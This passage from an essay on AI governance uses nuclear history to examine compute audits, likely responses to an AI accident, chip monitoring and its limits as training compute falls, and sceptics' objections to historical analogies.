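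Audits might supply some of what is missing. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every computing job, publish the totals perhaps every two weeks and describe a random sample of the projects they classed as harmless. They think that with extra checks an auditor could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. In a post introducing the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by a year. Nobody has tried the scheme, and these figures are its designers' own estimates.

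### What a serious AI accident would do

Suppose an AI agent kills several people or shuts down a country's payment system, and investigators trace the failure to a frontier model. The record of nuclear reactors is a better basis for forecasting what would happen next than a single episode, because it covers two major accidents and many countries.

Public opinion would probably move quickly after an AI accident and then partly recover. Opposition to new nuclear plants rose by about 15 points after Three Mile Island. A similar jump would take the share of Americans who think AI is developing too fast from 64% to almost 80%. But policy would depend more on whether people who were already worried began to vote on the issue.

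Most AI products would stay on sale after an AI accident. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American regulators ordered changes at existing reactors but let most of them run. An AI customer who loses one model can often switch to a rival's within days, much faster than a utility can replace a reactor. An AI accident might therefore cost one company a great deal without shrinking the industry much.

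Whether an AI accident reduced investment would depend largely on demand. American reactor orders had already collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island. Spending on AI hardware is still growing fast, so an accident now would be more likely to add costs and delays than to end construction. An accident when investors were already pulling back could speed up a collapse.

Without an AI equivalent of the nuclear regulator, the government would probably start with an improvised order, like the export controls of June 2026, and write lasting rules on testing and incident reports later. Companies might also inspect one another, as nuclear utilities did, since an accident at one would damage trust in all of them. If the pattern after Chernobyl held, development would slow most in democracies, and some of it would shift elsewhere.

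Democracies that stopped building reactors relied on older, riskier ones for longer, but slowing AI development may not increase risk in the same way. Older AI models have weaker safeguards, but they are also less capable, so using them for another year may be safer than rushing out a replacement.

Most likely, the government will withdraw a model or two, new rules on testing and reporting will follow within about a year, and spending on AI will keep growing. This forecast would be wrong if the country banned the training of large models for a year while demand was still rising. The attack on Hugging Face was a small early test of the forecast. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, the White House obtained voluntary promises, and public opinion hardly changed, much like the muted response to reactor accidents before 1979. But nobody died in the attack, and the history of reactor accidents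 is no guide to the response to an accident that kills millions.

### Chips and fissile material

Nuclear inspectors concentrate on fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that every bomb needs. The nearest equivalent in AI is advanced chips, which only a few companies can make.

Ownership is fairly concentrated too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that the equivalent of 12 to 16 million Nvidia H100 chips were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI accounted for roughly 20–30% of the total, and Google and Meta owned around a third. That leaves at least a third with others, whom inspectors would also have to check.

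Hatz cites two weaknesses in the comparison with nuclear technology, both from work by Girish Sastry and colleagues. Chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect than uranium. And someone who steals a trained model's weights gets the finished product without needing the chips that trained it, whereas a nuclear bomb can't be copied.

The computing power needed for a given AI ability falls every year, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency has for decades treated 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb. Over time, this difference may matter most. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, the threshold above which California's SB 53 applies.

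At the H100's usual working speed, about 32,000 chips could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in three months. That is less than 0.3% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025, so inspectors who accounted for 99% of them could still miss enough for about four or five training runs of that size. The electricity would be harder to hide, since 32,000 chips need about 40 to 60 megawatts. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then three years later about 1,200 chips and two megawatts would be enough to train an equally capable model.

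backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called Kaplan's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan was describing most of the models, and that the strongest ones could have needed more. Nesov guessed that even with the latest methods, a model as good as Fable 5 would still take about 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The disclosure weakens fixed thresholds much more than it weakens the case for knowing where the chips are.

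Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower the threshold whenever a new model matches an older one with less computing. Another option is to limit a measure closer to ability. In November OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Those later stages can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Larsen and colleagues add that companies could game the measure, because a very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have an infinitely bad score.

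A country without fissile material can't build a nuclear bomb, however clever its physicists are. Inspectors can't yet measure any input to AI that limits development as reliably. Controls on chips could delay a country or company for some years, but the length of the delay depends on algorithms, which inspectors can't count.

### The sceptics' case against analogies

Sceptics suspect that people decide what they want for AI and then choose a past technology that supports it. Vermeer (2024) gives them some support in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the think tank RAND, noting that people already use such comparisons to justify particular policies. Sam Altman has suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would let private companies keep building AI under supervision. Mozilla, which promotes open software, wants openness and broad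 access, which is closer to the history of the internet. The Future of Life Institute wants a halt, and its proposals parallel the genetic engineering moratorium.

People who compare AGI to the same technology can still draw different conclusions. According to Hatz's review, Mauricio Baker concludes from nuclear arms control that governments could make the problems of verifying an AI treaty manageable, while others look at the same history and doubt it.

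One reply is to use several comparisons at once. Vermeer matches four technologies to different kinds of AI. The nuclear model may suit an AI system that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, but the rules for genetic engineering are a better guide for one that is dangerous and cheap. Anyone who cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty must then show that the AI in question has the features that suit the nuclear model. This makes it harder to pick a convenient case, provided that people choose the features to compare before they know which policy those features favor.

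Lists of earlier technologies are biased towards the cases people remember. Nuclear technology and genetic engineering appear on most of them because people fought over them. In Verfassungsblog, Matthijs Maas mentions a forgotten case from AI's history. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. DARPA could redirect that research because it was paying for it, whereas no government was paying for the frontier companies' research in 2026.

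Adding more cases also can't show what happens when a technology does research towards its own successor, as Anthropic's models already do, because no reactor, plasmid or seed did this. The companies and governments involved have much the same reasons to resist control as their predecessors had, so forecasts based on earlier technologies are more likely to be wrong about how much time there is to act than about who will resist.
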